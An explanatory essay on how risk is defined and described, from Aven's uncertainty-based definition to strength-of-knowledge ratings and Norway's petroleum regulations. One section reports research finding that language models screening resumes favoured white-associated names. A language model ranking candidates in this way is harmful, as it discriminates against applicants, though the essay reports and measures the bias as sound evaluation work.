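Aven defends this definition by giving cases in which the others fail. The UK Cabinet Office, for example, wrote that risk refers to uncertainty of outcome. Aven replies that the number of road deaths in a country changes little from year to year. If such deaths were independent and averaged 3,000 a year, the total would be between about 2,900 and 3,100 in 19 years out of 20. A government that equated risk with uncertainty would have to call this risk small. A defender of the Cabinet Office could rightly answer that each driver is still uncertain about being among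 the 3,000, but the government would also want its definition to take account of the number of deaths.

Like Kaplan and Garrick, Aven argues against expected loss because a small average can hide a catastrophe. An expected loss of 0.01 deaths could mean a one in 100 million chance of a million deaths. A list of scenarios with their probabilities would show that catastrophe, so the argument counts against averages but gives no reason to drop probability.

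Aven rejects expected disutility as a definition of risk because it makes the decision-maker's preferences part of the risk. Two owners who disagree about how bad an injury is would then face different risks from the same truck. Some decision-makers also don't want to commit to a formula for their preferences, and analysts should still be able to tell them what the risk is.

The definitions in the third group identify risk with an event or a consequence. Aven objects that people could not then call a risk high or low, or compare the risks of two options, because an event is not a matter of degree. This objection is weaker than it looks, because (A, C, U) does not rank options either until somebody describes the consequences and the uncertainty. Aven himself notes that the American sociologist Eugene Rosa, who defines risk as an event or situation, describes risk using the same three elements.

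The definition of risk with the widest official use is probably the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", from ISO 31000, the risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). (For safety standards, ISO instead defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.) Aven accepts that risk has to do with uncertainty but questions whether it is an *effect* of uncertainty. He also asks whether risk can exist if nobody has defined any objectives.

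Suppose the factory's only stated objective is to move 500 pallets an hour. Read literally, the ISO definition would count an injury to a worker as a risk only if it slowed the pallets. A supporter could reply that avoiding injuries is an objective whether or not the factory has written it down. Aven and the Society for Risk Analysis both allow this kind of reading, under which the ISO definition is a version of (A, C, U) with the consequences measured against objectives. The main problem is then the vague wording, which Aven expects experts to interpret in many different ways.

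### Two descriptions of the same risk

An analyst who accepts (A, C, U) still has to report something, and probabilities come back in at this point. Aven gives one form of risk description for analysts who work with frequencies and another for those who work with degrees of belief:

Frequencies: (A, C, Pf*, U(Pf*), U, K)

Knowledge-based probabilities: (A, C, U, Ps, K)

Pf is the true but unknown frequency of an event, and Pf* is an estimate of it. Ps is a knowledge-based probability (the *s* stands for "subjective"). K is the background knowledge, meaning the data, models and assumptions on which everything else rests. For the factory's detector, with its 10 misses in 10,000 staged encounters, the two descriptions could look like this:

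| Element | With frequencies | With knowledge-based probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Events (A) | The detector misses a person | The same |
| Consequences (C) | Anything from no harm to a death | The same |
| Probability | Pf* = 0.1%, the measured miss rate | Ps = 0.11%, the engineers' degree of belief in a miss at the next encounter |
| Uncertainty about the estimate | U(Pf*): a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.18% | None |
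| Other uncertainty (U) | Whether workers crouch more often than in the tests, or wear reflective vests | The same |
| Background knowledge (K) | The recordings, and the assumption that the staged encounters resemble real ones | The same, plus the engineers' starting belief about the miss rate |

A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, here 95%. Aven points out that the interval reflects the variation in the data but not whether the data are relevant. If the engineers used the wrong clothes in the staged encounters, the interval will be just as narrow. The description therefore needs the separate entry U.

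The table entry is "None" because a degree of belief is not an estimate of anything, so there is no true value it could differ from. In Aven's view, it makes no sense to speak of uncertainty about a knowledge-based probability. The engineers can still be uncertain about the detector's long-run miss rate, and the 0.11% is the average of their probability distribution for that rate.

Aven considers the knowledge-based description more general because it does not require a long-run frequency to exist. The engineers can reasonably imagine an endless series of encounters with people in a truck's path. They can't imagine such a series for a particular employee sabotaging the trucks next month, but they can still say how strongly they believe it will happen.

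Aven also gives a mixed form, (A, C, U, Pf*, Ps(Pf), K), in which a knowledge-based distribution Ps(Pf) expresses the uncertainty about the frequency. This is Kaplan and Garrick's second-level definition plus the background knowledge and the uncertainties that the distribution leaves out. In practice, an analyst who follows Aven might do much the same calculations as one who follows Kaplan and Garrick, and add a discussion of that knowledge and those uncertainties.

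### The case for keeping probability

Since the two approaches are so close, a critic may ask whether the change is necessary. The 1970s analyst could have disclosed much of the uncertainty about divers by using probability more fully. Suppose the analyst was 90% sure that diving harms one diver in 1,000, but saw a 10% chance that it harms 91 in 1,000. The average is still 1%:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1.0%

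Anyone who saw both possibilities, not just their average, would have known that the work might be far more dangerous than a 1% probability would mean. Kaplan and Garrick's second-level definition already requires the analyst to show both possibilities.

Many Bayesian statisticians go further and hold that probability is enough to express all uncertainty. *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* (Aven and Zio, 2010) reports several of their arguments. Some researchers want to replace single probabilities with intervals, such as "between 5% and 30%", when knowledge is poor. Dennis Lindley, a British statistician, objected that this adds complexity for no good reason. Another argument is that using intervals confuses what a probability means with the practical difficulty of measuring one.

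José Bernardo and Adrian Smith compared the problem to reading an instrument. A scientist who can tell only that a reading lies between 3.126 and 3.135 writes down 3.13 and carries on. Similarly, an engineer who hesitates between 0.10% and 0.12% has reached the limit of what he or she can measure, but that doesn't make probability the wrong scale. On this view, researchers should work on better ways to elicit probabilities from experts.

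In a 2010 exchange in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Aven defended the use of probabilities over intervals. *On the Need for Restricting the Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessments* (Aven, 2010) considers the complaint that probabilities are too precise when the knowledge behind them is poor. Aven argues that this complaint assumes a risk assessment should report the true risk objectively. He argues that if the purpose is to tell decision-makers how uncertain the analysts are, an interval often gives them too little help.

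In one response, *Representation, Propagation, and Decision Issues in Risk Analysis Under Incomplete Probabilistic Information*, Dubois (2010) recommended using both kinds of analysis together and argued that intervals and related methods can also express expert judgment without making it look more precise than it is. In another, *Probability Theory and Consistent Reasoning*, North (2010) called the introduction of such alternatives "a step in the wrong direction" and doubted that they were useful even as theoretical research. All three authors wanted to keep probability but disagreed about what, if anything, should accompany it.

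Decision theory offers another defense. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage listed conditions that a consistent person's choices should satisfy. He proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if they had assigned a single probability to every event. Borgonovo and colleagues fit the triplets into this theory. They warn that analysts who treat risk as separate from any decision may lose sight of what the analysis is for.

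They also show that decision theory can take weak knowledge into account. Suppose the factory can buy either of two emergency brakes. Long experience shows that the old model works in 90% of emergencies. The new model works in either 80% or 100% of emergencies, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Both models have an average success rate of 90%, so a manager who looked only at the average would be indifferent between them.

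A manager who dislikes this type of uncertainty can use a different formula, which Borgonovo and colleagues take from work on robust decisions:

V = −(1/λ) × ln(sum over all possible success rates r of m(r) × e^(−λr))

Here m(r) is the probability that r is the true success rate, and λ (lambda) expresses how strongly the manager dislikes not knowing it. The old brake scores 0.90 for every value of λ, but the new brake's score depends on the manager:

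| Dislike of uncertainty (λ) | Score of the new brake |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| Extremely large | 0.80 |

If the factory requires a score of at least 0.85, a manager with a λ of 10 would accept the new brake and a manager with a λ of 20 would not, even though they agree on every probability. So poor knowledge can change a decision without changing the definition of risk. But the formula covers only possibilities that somebody has assigned a probability. If the new brake fails completely in freezing weather and nobody has thought of that, its score will not reflect the failure, whatever the value of λ.

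### Aven's reply

Aven and Zio agree that an analyst can always assign a probability, but they object that the number doesn't show what it is based on. An analyst might assign a probability of 0.7 in two situations, one with a lot of relevant data and the other with almost none. Flage and colleagues write this as P(A|K₁) = P(A|K₂), where the probability of an event A is the same under two very different states of background knowledge, K₁ and K₂.

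Lindley had suggested showing the difference by writing the probability of heads as 100/200 for an ordinary coin and as 1/2 for a process about which the assessor knows nothing. Flage and colleagues point out that this takes two numbers, just as an interval does. The larger numbers also show only how much evidence there is, not whether it is relevant. For example, a test of 10,000 encounters would look like strong evidence even if the people in it wore the wrong clothes.

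A Bayesian could respond by making the doubtful assumption part of the calculation. Suppose the engineers are unsure whether the lamps in an aisle are working. They think the detector misses 0.1% of people if the lamps work and 2% if they don't, and they are 95% sure that the lamps work. The probability of a miss is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

The result no longer depends on the assumption that the lamps work, but it now depends on the 95% and the 2%, which have assumptions of their own. Aven and Zio accept that analysts can deal with individual assumptions in this way, but argue that every probability will always be conditional on some background knowledge.

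Whether this matters depends partly on who makes the decision. Flage and colleagues concede that probability may be enough when the same person assesses the risk and decides what to do about it. A safety manager who calculates the 0.195% knows which parts of it are guesses. But usually an analyst passes the results to someone else, such as a factory owner or a politician, who sees only the number. Flage and colleagues therefore want every risk assessment to report the background knowledge along with the probabilities.

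This is a good argument for a fuller risk description, but it may not require a new definition of risk. An analyst could keep the triplets and add a frank account of the assumptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not need to redefine risk when it told its staff, after the Lewis committee's review, to state the uncertainty in the reactor study's curves.

Aven's answer is that definitions affect what analysts look for. If risk consists of scenarios, probabilities and consequences, an analyst who has listed them all may feel that the job is done. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how analysts behave, and the examples of the divers and the oil equipment don't test it. They show that probabilities can mislead, but not that analysts with another definition would have done better. (Norway's petroleum regulator later adopted a definition of Aven's type, which provides some practical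 experience.)

How a decision-maker should combine the parts of Aven's description is also unclear. Suppose one detector has a miss probability of 0.2%, supported by strong evidence, and another has 0.1%, supported by weak evidence. With the formula for the brakes, a manager could calculate which detector is better, given a distribution for each miss rate and a value for λ. Aven and his colleagues offer no such formula. They doubt that any formula can capture all the uncertainty, and leave the final weighing to the decision-maker's judgment.

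Researchers also have no agreed rule for when the data are good enough to use probability alone. Some would use it only when they have plenty of data. Flage and colleagues find this hard to apply, because with enough data the frequency would be known and nobody would need a probability to express uncertainty about it.

### Seven definitions in one glossary

In *The risk concept*, Aven (2012) reviews the history of these definitions and concludes that over the previous 15 to 20 years, researchers had moved from narrow definitions based on probability toward ones that emphasize events, consequences and uncertainties. But he also finds that expected values and probability-based definitions still strongly influenced the field. Aven was a leading advocate of the change, so his review is partly a history of his own side of the argument.

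*A Multidisciplinary Review into the Evolution of Risk Concepts* (Xu, Reniers and Yang, 2024) compares nine disciplines, from mathematics to medicine, and suggests that usage is still far from uniform. It cites Aven's account of the shift toward uncertainty, but it also describes a different usage in economics, where Frank Knight in 1921 reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainty. Aven's definition also covers unmeasurable uncertainty, so an event with no usable statistics could count as a risk under his definition but not under Knight's.

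The Society for Risk Analysis, whose first committee had given up on defining risk, tried again in 2014. The new committee, led by Aven, started from the view that agreement on one set of definitions was unrealistic. Its glossary gives seven definitions of risk, beginning with "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" and including a verbal form of (A, C, U) and Aven and Renn's version. *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), a companion paper by most of the same people, describes the seven as expressing basically the same idea. Its preface states that not all of its authors agree with everything in it.

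The glossary is less neutral than the number of definitions suggests. Like Aven, it separates definitions of risk from ways of measuring or describing it, and none of its seven definitions mentions probability. It lists Kaplan and Garrick's triplets among the measures, next to expected loss, and the committee states that none of these measures "can be viewed as risk itself". The same list includes a description like Aven's, which combines specified consequences, a measure of the uncertainty about them, the background knowledge, and a judgment of how strong that knowledge is.

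## How can the knowledge behind a probability be judged?

Aven's risk description includes the background knowledge behind each probability. But a factory owner who receives a list of data, models and assumptions may still not know how far to trust the probability. Analysts can help by also rating the strength of knowledge, which is how well the background knowledge supports the probability. Flage and Aven (2009) proposed a way to do this in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, and several later researchers have used or adapted it.

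### Four conditions and a test of sensitivity

Flage and Aven give the example of an offshore installation where gas might leak into a compressor module and explode. To estimate the probability that the gas ignites, the analyst has to know how it spreads, but has only a crude model. The analyst also assumes an average number of people in the area, although the actual number varies a lot. Flage and Aven call such weak points uncertainty factors. An analyst should rate a factor as highly uncertain if at least one of these conditions holds:

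- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
- Data are missing or unreliable.
- Experts disagree.
- Nobody understands the phenomena well, or the models are missing or predict poorly.

Uncertainty counts as low only if the assumptions are very reasonable, the data are plentiful and reliable, the experts broadly agree, and the phenomena are familiar enough for models to predict them accurately. Cases between low and high count as moderate. Later papers mostly reverse the scale, so low uncertainty becomes strong knowledge and high uncertainty becomes weak knowledge.

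A highly uncertain factor may have little effect on the conclusion. To check, the analyst changes its value and sees whether the conclusion changes, for instance because the calculated risk now exceeds a limit. Sensitivity is significant if a fairly small change in the value changes the conclusion, and minor if only an unrealistically large one would. In Flage and Aven's example, a worker's calculated risk of death is 2 in 10,000 a year. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, an error in one assumption would have to multiply the risk by five to affect the decision.

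Flage and Aven also point out that a safety measure can be worthwhile even if it barely changes the calculated risk, because it may reduce uncertainty. If the factory with the driverless trucks filmed its aisles for a month, its estimate of the detector's miss rate might stay at 0.1%, but the engineers would no longer have to guess how often people crouch there.

### Rating each assumption

Flage and Berner (2018), in *Uncertain Assumptions in (Semi-)quantitative Risk Assessments*, apply the same ideas to individual assumptions. The analyst judges how likely an assumption is to be wrong, how much the calculated risk would change if it were, and how strong the knowledge behind those two judgments is. The answers determine what the analyst should do:

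| | Strong knowledge | Moderate or weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to be wrong, with little effect on the risk | Keep the assumption and list it as non-critical | Keep it, and tell the decision-maker that the knowledge is weaker |
| Either fairly likely to be wrong or important to the result, but not both | Keep it, and report how it could fail and what would follow | The same, if necessary with ranges instead of single probabilities |
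| Fairly likely to be wrong and important to the result | Replace it with a probability distribution | Replace it with a distribution and report how that could be wrong, or calculate a range for the risk |

Flage and Berner's examples come from a risk assessment for refueling ferries with liquefied natural gas. The analysts used a distribution for wind speed and direction because good weather statistics exist, and assuming the most likely values would often be wrong in ways that matter. They had less evidence about the time needed to detect and stop a leak. Their best judgment was 90 seconds, but others argued for 36, and the analysts thought a much longer time was quite possible. Flage and Berner suggest a range from 36 to 300 seconds.

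An assumption can be wrong even when experts have strong knowledge about it. Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, rated ten assumptions in a model of river flooding at a French nuclear plant. One was that engineers can use records of past floods to calculate the probability of floods larger than any on record. Experts from the plant's operator gave a 50% chance that this assumption was wrong, and believed the true probability could be 50% higher than the model's. An error of 24% would have been enough to exceed the safety limit, which the researchers set for illustration. The experts rated their knowledge about this as strong, and the assumption was one of four rated very critical.

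### Two detectors with the same error rate

Suppose the factory has to choose between two detectors, each of which missed 10 people in 10,000 test encounters. The factory accepts a detector only if its engineers estimate the miss rate at 0.2% or less. These results give an estimate of 0.11% for each detector, the same as for the factory's original detector, so both pass.

The vendor of one detector tested it on footage from the factory itself. All ten people it missed were crouching beside pallets. The other vendor used public images, mostly of streets, and can't explain the misses. The engineers might rate the knowledge behind the two estimates like this:

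| | Tested on factory footage | Tested on public images |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Moderate: the engineers can explain all ten misses but can't rule out other blind spots | Weak: nobody can explain the misses |
| Data | Strong: 10,000 encounters from every shift | Moderate: 10,000 correctly labeled images, but none from a factory |
| Assumptions | Strong: the test conditions are those of the factory | Weak: street scenes stand in for factory aisles |
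| Expert agreement | Strong: the vendor and the engineers agree | Weak: they disagree about whether the test is relevant |
| Overall | Moderate | Weak |

The most important assumption behind both estimates is that the people in the test resemble those the trucks will meet. The result for the detector tested in the factory is sensitive to this assumption, because the miss rate would reach the limit if crouching rose from 10 to 20 encounters in 10,000. But months of footage show how often people crouch, so the engineers have good reason to think such a rise is unlikely. They can keep the estimate and report what would invalidate it. With this information, the owner can keep the trucks out of the packing hall, where people crouch in one encounter in 50.

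For the detector tested on public images, the engineers don't know whether the factory is harder than the street. Suppose they think the miss rate there is either 0.1%, as in the test, or 1%. They can say only that the probability of the higher rate is somewhere between 5% and 50%. The probability of a miss at the next encounter then lies between these two values:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.145%

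0.50 × 0.1% + 0.50 × 1% = 0.55%

The 0.2% limit falls inside this range. The owner could therefore reasonably accept the first detector, with the restriction on the packing hall, and postpone deciding on the second until somebody has tested it in the factory.

A Bayesian analyst could reach the same decision with ordinary probabilities, but would have to choose a single figure between 5% and 50%. The analyst would reject the detector if that figure were above about 11% and accept it if it were lower. The engineers have little basis for deciding whether the figure should be above or below 11%.

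The explanation for the ten misses may also be wrong, because people can usually find something that ten cases have in common. The engineers should test it by staging new encounters. If the detector misses people who crouch and detects those who don't, the explanation is much better supported than if it only fits the original ten.

### Intervals, possibilities and evidence

The range from 0.145% to 0.55% is an interval probability. In Aven and Zio's urn comparison, this means that the engineers consider a miss more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 0.145% of the balls are red, and less likely than drawing one from an urn in which 0.55% are red. The interval lets the engineers avoid claiming more precision than their knowledge supports. However, the owner may get no clear answer, as here, and doesn't learn which part of the range the engineers find most credible.

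In possibility theory, the analyst instead grades every value from 0 (impossible) to 1 (not at all surprising). Suppose the engineers rule out miss rates below 0.1%, give 0.1% a grade of 1, and lower the grade in a straight line until it reaches 0 at a miss rate of 2%. The owner wants to know the probability that the miss rate is within the 0.2% limit. The upper bound on that probability is the highest grade of any rate within the limit, which is 1. The lower bound is 1 minus the highest grade of any rate above the limit. That grade is about 0.95, so the probability is between about 5% and 100%. The engineers have assumed very little beyond what they know, but the owner has to learn a new scale, and the range is so wide that it is almost useless.

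Evidence theory lets an assessor leave some belief unassigned. Suppose the test on public images, if relevant to the factory, shows that the detector meets the limit, and the owner gives a 60% chance that it is relevant. The owner then has a belief of 0.6 that the detector meets the limit and a belief of 0 that it doesn't, because no evidence points to failure. The other 0.4 represents ignorance. Using separate beliefs distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence of failure, which a single probability can't do. But people used to ordinary probability could easily take a belief of 0 to mean that failure is impossible.

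Aven and Zio report a calculation for a backup safety system in a nuclear reactor, in which engineers described some failure rates with probabilities and others with possibilities. The calculation gave a probability of between 21% and 61% that the system's chance of failing on demand was at most 1%. Aven and Zio find such methods extremely difficult to understand and expect that decision-makers would usually reject them. They recommend ordinary probabilities with a qualitative assessment of the uncertainty factors, and see intervals mainly as a way to draw attention to key assumptions. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review that began with about 370 candidate publications, Kutej and Rass (2026) find that probabilistic methods still predominate and that many fields make limited practical use of the alternatives.

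### Fairness tests of AI hiring tools

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies Aven's ideas to research on whether hiring software treats different groups fairly. It checks whether each fairness metric in an earlier survey of 22 studies meets the mathematical requirements for a probability, and whether the studies reported how much their results could vary. The abstract gives the number of metrics as 22, but the table lists 21.

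Only one of the 21 metrics qualified as a probability. It measures how well a program can guess a trait such as an applicant's gender from the rest of the application. The other 20 measure the size of unfairness, such as the difference between two groups' selection rates. Of 28 sets of results, 21 (75%) had no estimate of variability, such as a confidence interval or standard deviation. Wilson and colleagues also found no study that formally expressed epistemic uncertainty.

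The 75% is the more informative result. Researchers can express uncertainty about a metric that isn't a probability, for example by putting a confidence interval around a difference in selection rates, but in most cases they didn't.

Wilson and colleagues then reanalyzed data from a 2024 study by two of them, in which language models ranked equally qualified candidates whose names suggested different races and genders. The original study reported that the models significantly preferred white-associated names in 85.1% of tests. That figure measures how often the preference occurred, but not how strong it was. The top 50 places in such a test could have gone to 30 white and 20 Black candidates, or to 50 white candidates and no Black ones.

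The reanalysis focuses on one model, GritLM, and on Black and white men's résumés. It measures unfairness by dividing the lower group's selection rate by the higher group's, so that 1 means equal treatment. The ratio averaged 0.763, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.759 to 0.768, but in individual screenings it ranged from 0.042 to 1. How often the model discriminated depends on where one draws the line:

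| A screening is discriminatory if the ratio is below | Share of screenings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, a threshold from legal tradition | 55.4% | 54.1% to 56.7% |
| 0.666, the threshold for statistical significance | 20.7% | 19.7% to 21.8% |

Wilson and colleagues combine the two rows into an interval probability of harm from 19.67% to 56.70%. This is more than 14 times as wide as either confidence interval, so a reader who saw only one row would greatly underestimate the uncertainty. They attribute the difference to epistemic uncertainty about the right threshold. But what counts as discrimination is partly a legal and moral question, which more data about the model could not settle.

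Wilson and colleagues also propose a one-page "AI Risk Report Card". It has entries for the activity, the consequence, its severity, the aleatory uncertainty, the epistemic uncertainty (as a strength-of-knowledge rating) and the overall risk. In the card for GritLM, they report moderate harm, little variability and high epistemic uncertainty, and rate the overall risk as "very high". However, the criteria in the paper's appendix reserve that rating for potentially extreme consequences, and give moderate consequences with weak knowledge as an example of moderate risk. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the card is useful.

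### Are the ratings too subjective and too coarse?

Goerlandt and Reniers (2017), in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, agree that decision-makers should hear about weak evidence, but they criticize Flage and Aven's method because two assessors could rate the same case differently. In their example, there are no data and the model is poor, but the assumptions are reasonable and the experts agree. One assessor could call the uncertainty high because of the first two conditions, while another could call it moderate because of the last two.

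Flage and Aven responded with a clearer rule. Assessors rate each of the four aspects as strong, moderate or weak, and the weakest rating becomes the overall rating. The table for the two detectors follows this rule. Goerlandt and Reniers accept that the rule gives a unique result once the four aspects have been rated, but assessors can still disagree about what counts as "much" data or "broad" agreement.

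The rule can also give odd results. An analyst with good data, expert agreement and reasonable assumptions, but no model, would get an overall rating of strong. A colleague with the same evidence plus a crude model would get a rating of weak, despite having no less information.

The overall rating is also coarse. Four aspects with three possible ratings each give 81 combinations, of which one is strong overall, 15 are moderate and 65 are weak. (Goerlandt and Reniers miscount the last two as 16 and 64.) Some analysts move a risk up one category, such as from medium to high, whenever the knowledge is less than strong, which is the case for 80 of the 81 combinations. The combinations are not equally common in practice, so this doesn't show how many real risks would move up. But both of the factory's detectors would, and the difference between them would disappear, so the owner would learn more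 from the four separate ratings.

Averaging the ratings avoids some of these problems but requires weights. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues asked experts for the weights and added a fifth aspect, the experts' competence. The experts gave 42% of the weight to understanding of the phenomena and only 13% to data. On the 1-to-3 scale used, a case with no reliable data but top marks for everything else scores 2.74, which counts as strong but would be weak under Flage and Aven's rule.

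Raices Cruz and colleagues prefer numbers for epistemic uncertainty because they are unambiguous and because assessors can combine them systematically. This is an advantage over verbal ratings such as "moderate" and "weak", which can't be added together. Numbers can also be checked against what happens later, at least when an assessor makes many similar predictions. But they don't remove the subjectivity. If the engineers had given a 10% probability that the factory is harder than the street, the second detector would have passed, but that 10% would have been as much a matter of judgment as a rating of "weak".

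### Do the ratings improve decisions?

There is little direct evidence that they do. Berner and Flage (2016), in *Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions*, tried their rating of assumptions on a lifting operation in the oil and gas industry and concluded that an adjusted version gives analysts systematic guidance. This shows that analysts can use the method, but Berner and Flage were judging their own method on a single case.

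*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) found little about strength of knowledge in standards, but names DNV-RP-0671, a guideline for new technologies, as an exception. Norway's offshore standard NORSOK Z-013 also uses strength-of-knowledge ratings. Adoption shows that practitioners find the ratings plausible, but it doesn't show that the ratings have improved their decisions.

Siegrist (2019), in *Uncertainties about the Communication of Uncertainties*, reports that information about uncertainty can reduce people's trust in what they are told, and that he observed no positive effects. About half of the participants couldn't answer a simple question about a boxplot, a standard diagram of how data vary. These results are about the general public, not safety managers, and less trust may be the right response to weak evidence. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has published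 guidance on communicating uncertainty, but relied partly on its own judgment where evidence was missing.

None of these studies compared decisions made with and without strength-of-knowledge ratings, which would be a better test. Researchers could give two groups of safety managers the same test results for a set of detectors, add the ratings for one group only, and then see which group accepted fewer detectors that later performed badly in factories.

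## What changed when Norway's petroleum regulator redefined risk?

Norway's oil and gas companies have worked under an uncertainty-based definition of risk since 2015. All the companies got the new definition on the same day, so there is no comparison group. But researchers' interviews with people in the industry and the 2024 edition of the industry's main risk assessment standard give some evidence of what such a definition changes in practice.

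### The regulator's reasons

The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority) used to describe risk as a combination of probability and consequence. On January 1, 2015, it changed this to "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty", which is close to Aven's (C, U).

In its announcement, the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway said that risk analyses rest on assumptions and experience that may not be sound enough. It wanted to keep companies from making important decisions "on too flimsy a basis" and hoped the change would help reduce serious incidents. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025) work for the regulator, and Heide led the work on the new definition. They add that a narrow focus on probabilities and consequences suits stable, well-known processes, where reports of past incidents are a good guide.

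The announcement also states that the change "imposes no new requirements". The definition appears in the guidelines to section 11 of the framework regulations, and Havtil lists the section itself as last changed in 2011. Norwegian petroleum regulations mostly set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. So the industry association, Norwegian Oil and Gas, had to work out what the new wording meant "in purely practical terms", as Havtil's *Aerial perspective on risk* reports. It asked Aven, among others, for help.

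### A rule for weak knowledge

Petroleum Safety Authority Norway explained its expectations in a 2018 memorandum, *Integrated and unified risk management in the petroleum industry*. It expected analysts to state what knowledge and assumptions a probability rests on, how good they are, and what would follow if an assumption were wrong. It also expected them to look for possible surprises, especially facts that somebody else in the company or the industry already knows.

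The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 shows why such facts matter. According to the memorandum, crews on the rig had already been slow to detect several well kicks, which are sudden flows of fluid into a well. One of these kicks happened just over a month before the explosion, but nobody used the incidents to improve safety.

The memorandum also summarizes a rule from the industry association for deciding whether a calculated probability meets a risk acceptance criterion. It does so in either of these cases:

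- The probability is within the limit, and the knowledge is strong.
- The probability is within the limit by a big margin, and the knowledge is not weak.

Under the association's rule, no probability is low enough if the knowledge behind it is weak. In the factory with the driverless trucks, two detectors both had an estimated miss rate of 0.11%, within the limit of 0.2%. The detector tested on public images would fail under the rule because the knowledge behind its estimate is weak. The detector tested in the factory has moderate knowledge behind its estimate, so it would pass only if 0.11% is below 0.2% by a "big margin", which the memorandum doesn't quantify.

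Companies must also keep reducing risk after they meet the criterion. The memorandum's example is a subsea isolation valve, which can cut off the contents of a pipeline close to a platform. The Piper Alpha fire of 1988 became so serious partly because there were no such valves. Companies still leave them out of some projects, arguing that such accidents are improbable and the valves are expensive. The regulator wants companies to also consider the strength of the knowledge behind that probability and the worst that could happen, but it does not conclude that they must always install the valve.

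The memorandum describes taking account of uncertainty as a regulatory requirement but, like the 2015 announcement, says it adds no new requirements. Companies that already examined their assumptions therefore had little to change, while those that only compared a calculated number with a limit had much more to do.

### Two editions of NORSOK Z-013

NORSOK standards are technical standards for the Norwegian petroleum industry, written by experts from employers, unions and government. The regulations refer to one of them, Z-013, as a way to meet the risk assessment requirements. The 2010 edition of Z-013 stayed in force for nine years after the regulator changed its definition of risk.

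Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund (2025), in *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap*, compare the two editions:

| Term | 2010 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | The consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty |
| Probability | A number from 0 to 1, or a frequency per unit of time | A measure of uncertainty, variation or belief that follows the rules of probability |
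| Uncertainty | No definition, but analysts had to discuss it | Not knowing a true value or what an activity will lead to; may be aleatory or epistemic |
| Knowledge | Mentioned without a clear definition | Closely tied to uncertainty; analysts rate its strength, and designers take the rating into account |

The 2010 edition already addressed uncertainty by requiring analysts to document their assumptions, test how sensitive the results were to them, and discuss how wrong assumptions could lead to unexpected outcomes. The 2024 edition also requires them to assess how critical each assumption is. It suggests Flage and Berner's method for this in an annex that companies don't have to follow.

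Analysts must also rate the strength of knowledge when they first list the hazards of a new platform. They update this list for as long as the platform operates, so a hazard they once dismissed as negligible can return to the analysis if they learn more about it.

The new edition puts less weight on acceptance criteria. Sandøy (2024), who headed the group that revised the standard, explains in the presentation *NORSOK Z-013:2024* that evaluating risk is no longer limited to comparing it with such criteria. Samdal, a safety adviser at the oil company Equinor, says in the talk *Tilnærming til akseptkriterier i prosjekter og drift* that people traditionally thought about the criteria in black and white, with little awareness of uncertainty. They saw the calculations as playing with numbers and aimed to get under the limit.

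The standard has also dropped the risk matrix, a grid in which analysts place each risk by its probability and consequences. An ordinary matrix does not show the strength of knowledge.

Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues conclude that the new edition of the standard does a lot to bring practice closer to risk research but leaves the meaning of probability unclear. Suppose an analyst reports a probability of 1 in 20,000 a year that an accident will block a platform's escape routes. The standard now describes in more detail how to calculate such a figure, but it doesn't specify whether the figure is an estimated frequency or a degree of belief.

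Norway's general standard for risk assessment, NS 5814, takes a clearer position. *An uncertain risk concept* (Standal, Holen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2008 edition defined risk by the probability and consequences of an undesired event. The 2021 edition defines it as uncertainty about whether such an event will happen and what its consequences will be. Its authors hold that probabilities are always subjective and never estimates of a true value.

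### The validity envelope

The 2024 edition of Z-013 also introduces simplified methods, most of which come from the industry project RISP. Samdal (2023) gives the reasons for these methods in *JIP*, the project's collected reports. Full quantitative analyses needed very detailed information and often came too late to influence a platform's design. Analysts also started almost from scratch each time, even when the design was familiar.

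With a simplified method, engineers judge whether a new design is at least as safe as similar platforms already in operation, then use standard values for the fires, explosions and collisions it must withstand. This works only if the new platform really is similar, so each method has a validity envelope, the set of conditions under which engineers may use it. For gas explosions, the conditions include natural ventilation, natural gas as the only gas, and limits on the area's size and enclosure.

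The project's 2019 model for passing ships is another example. It allows engineers to design a platform without making it strong enough to survive a collision with a passing ship, but it assumes that the operator monitors ship traffic and has procedures for warning and evacuation, and that the platform stands well away from the nearest designated shipping lanes. If a design falls outside the envelope, the engineers need a more detailed analysis. They check whether it does separately for each hazard and area, so the simplified method for fires may be valid in an area where the one for explosions is not. The project warns that users who neglect the envelope may get wrong results.

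The factory could write a validity envelope for its detector, which might cover people walking upright through well-lit aisles in the kinds of clothes used in the tests. The envelope would then include the main aisles but not the packing hall, where people often crouch. The owner would know where the measured error rate applies without having to understand how the detector works.

The simplified methods still depend on probability. Norwegian rules set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for accidents that disable a main safety function, such as the escape routes. Projects that use RISP don't calculate this probability. They rely on the older, more detailed calculations that showed similar platforms met the limit.

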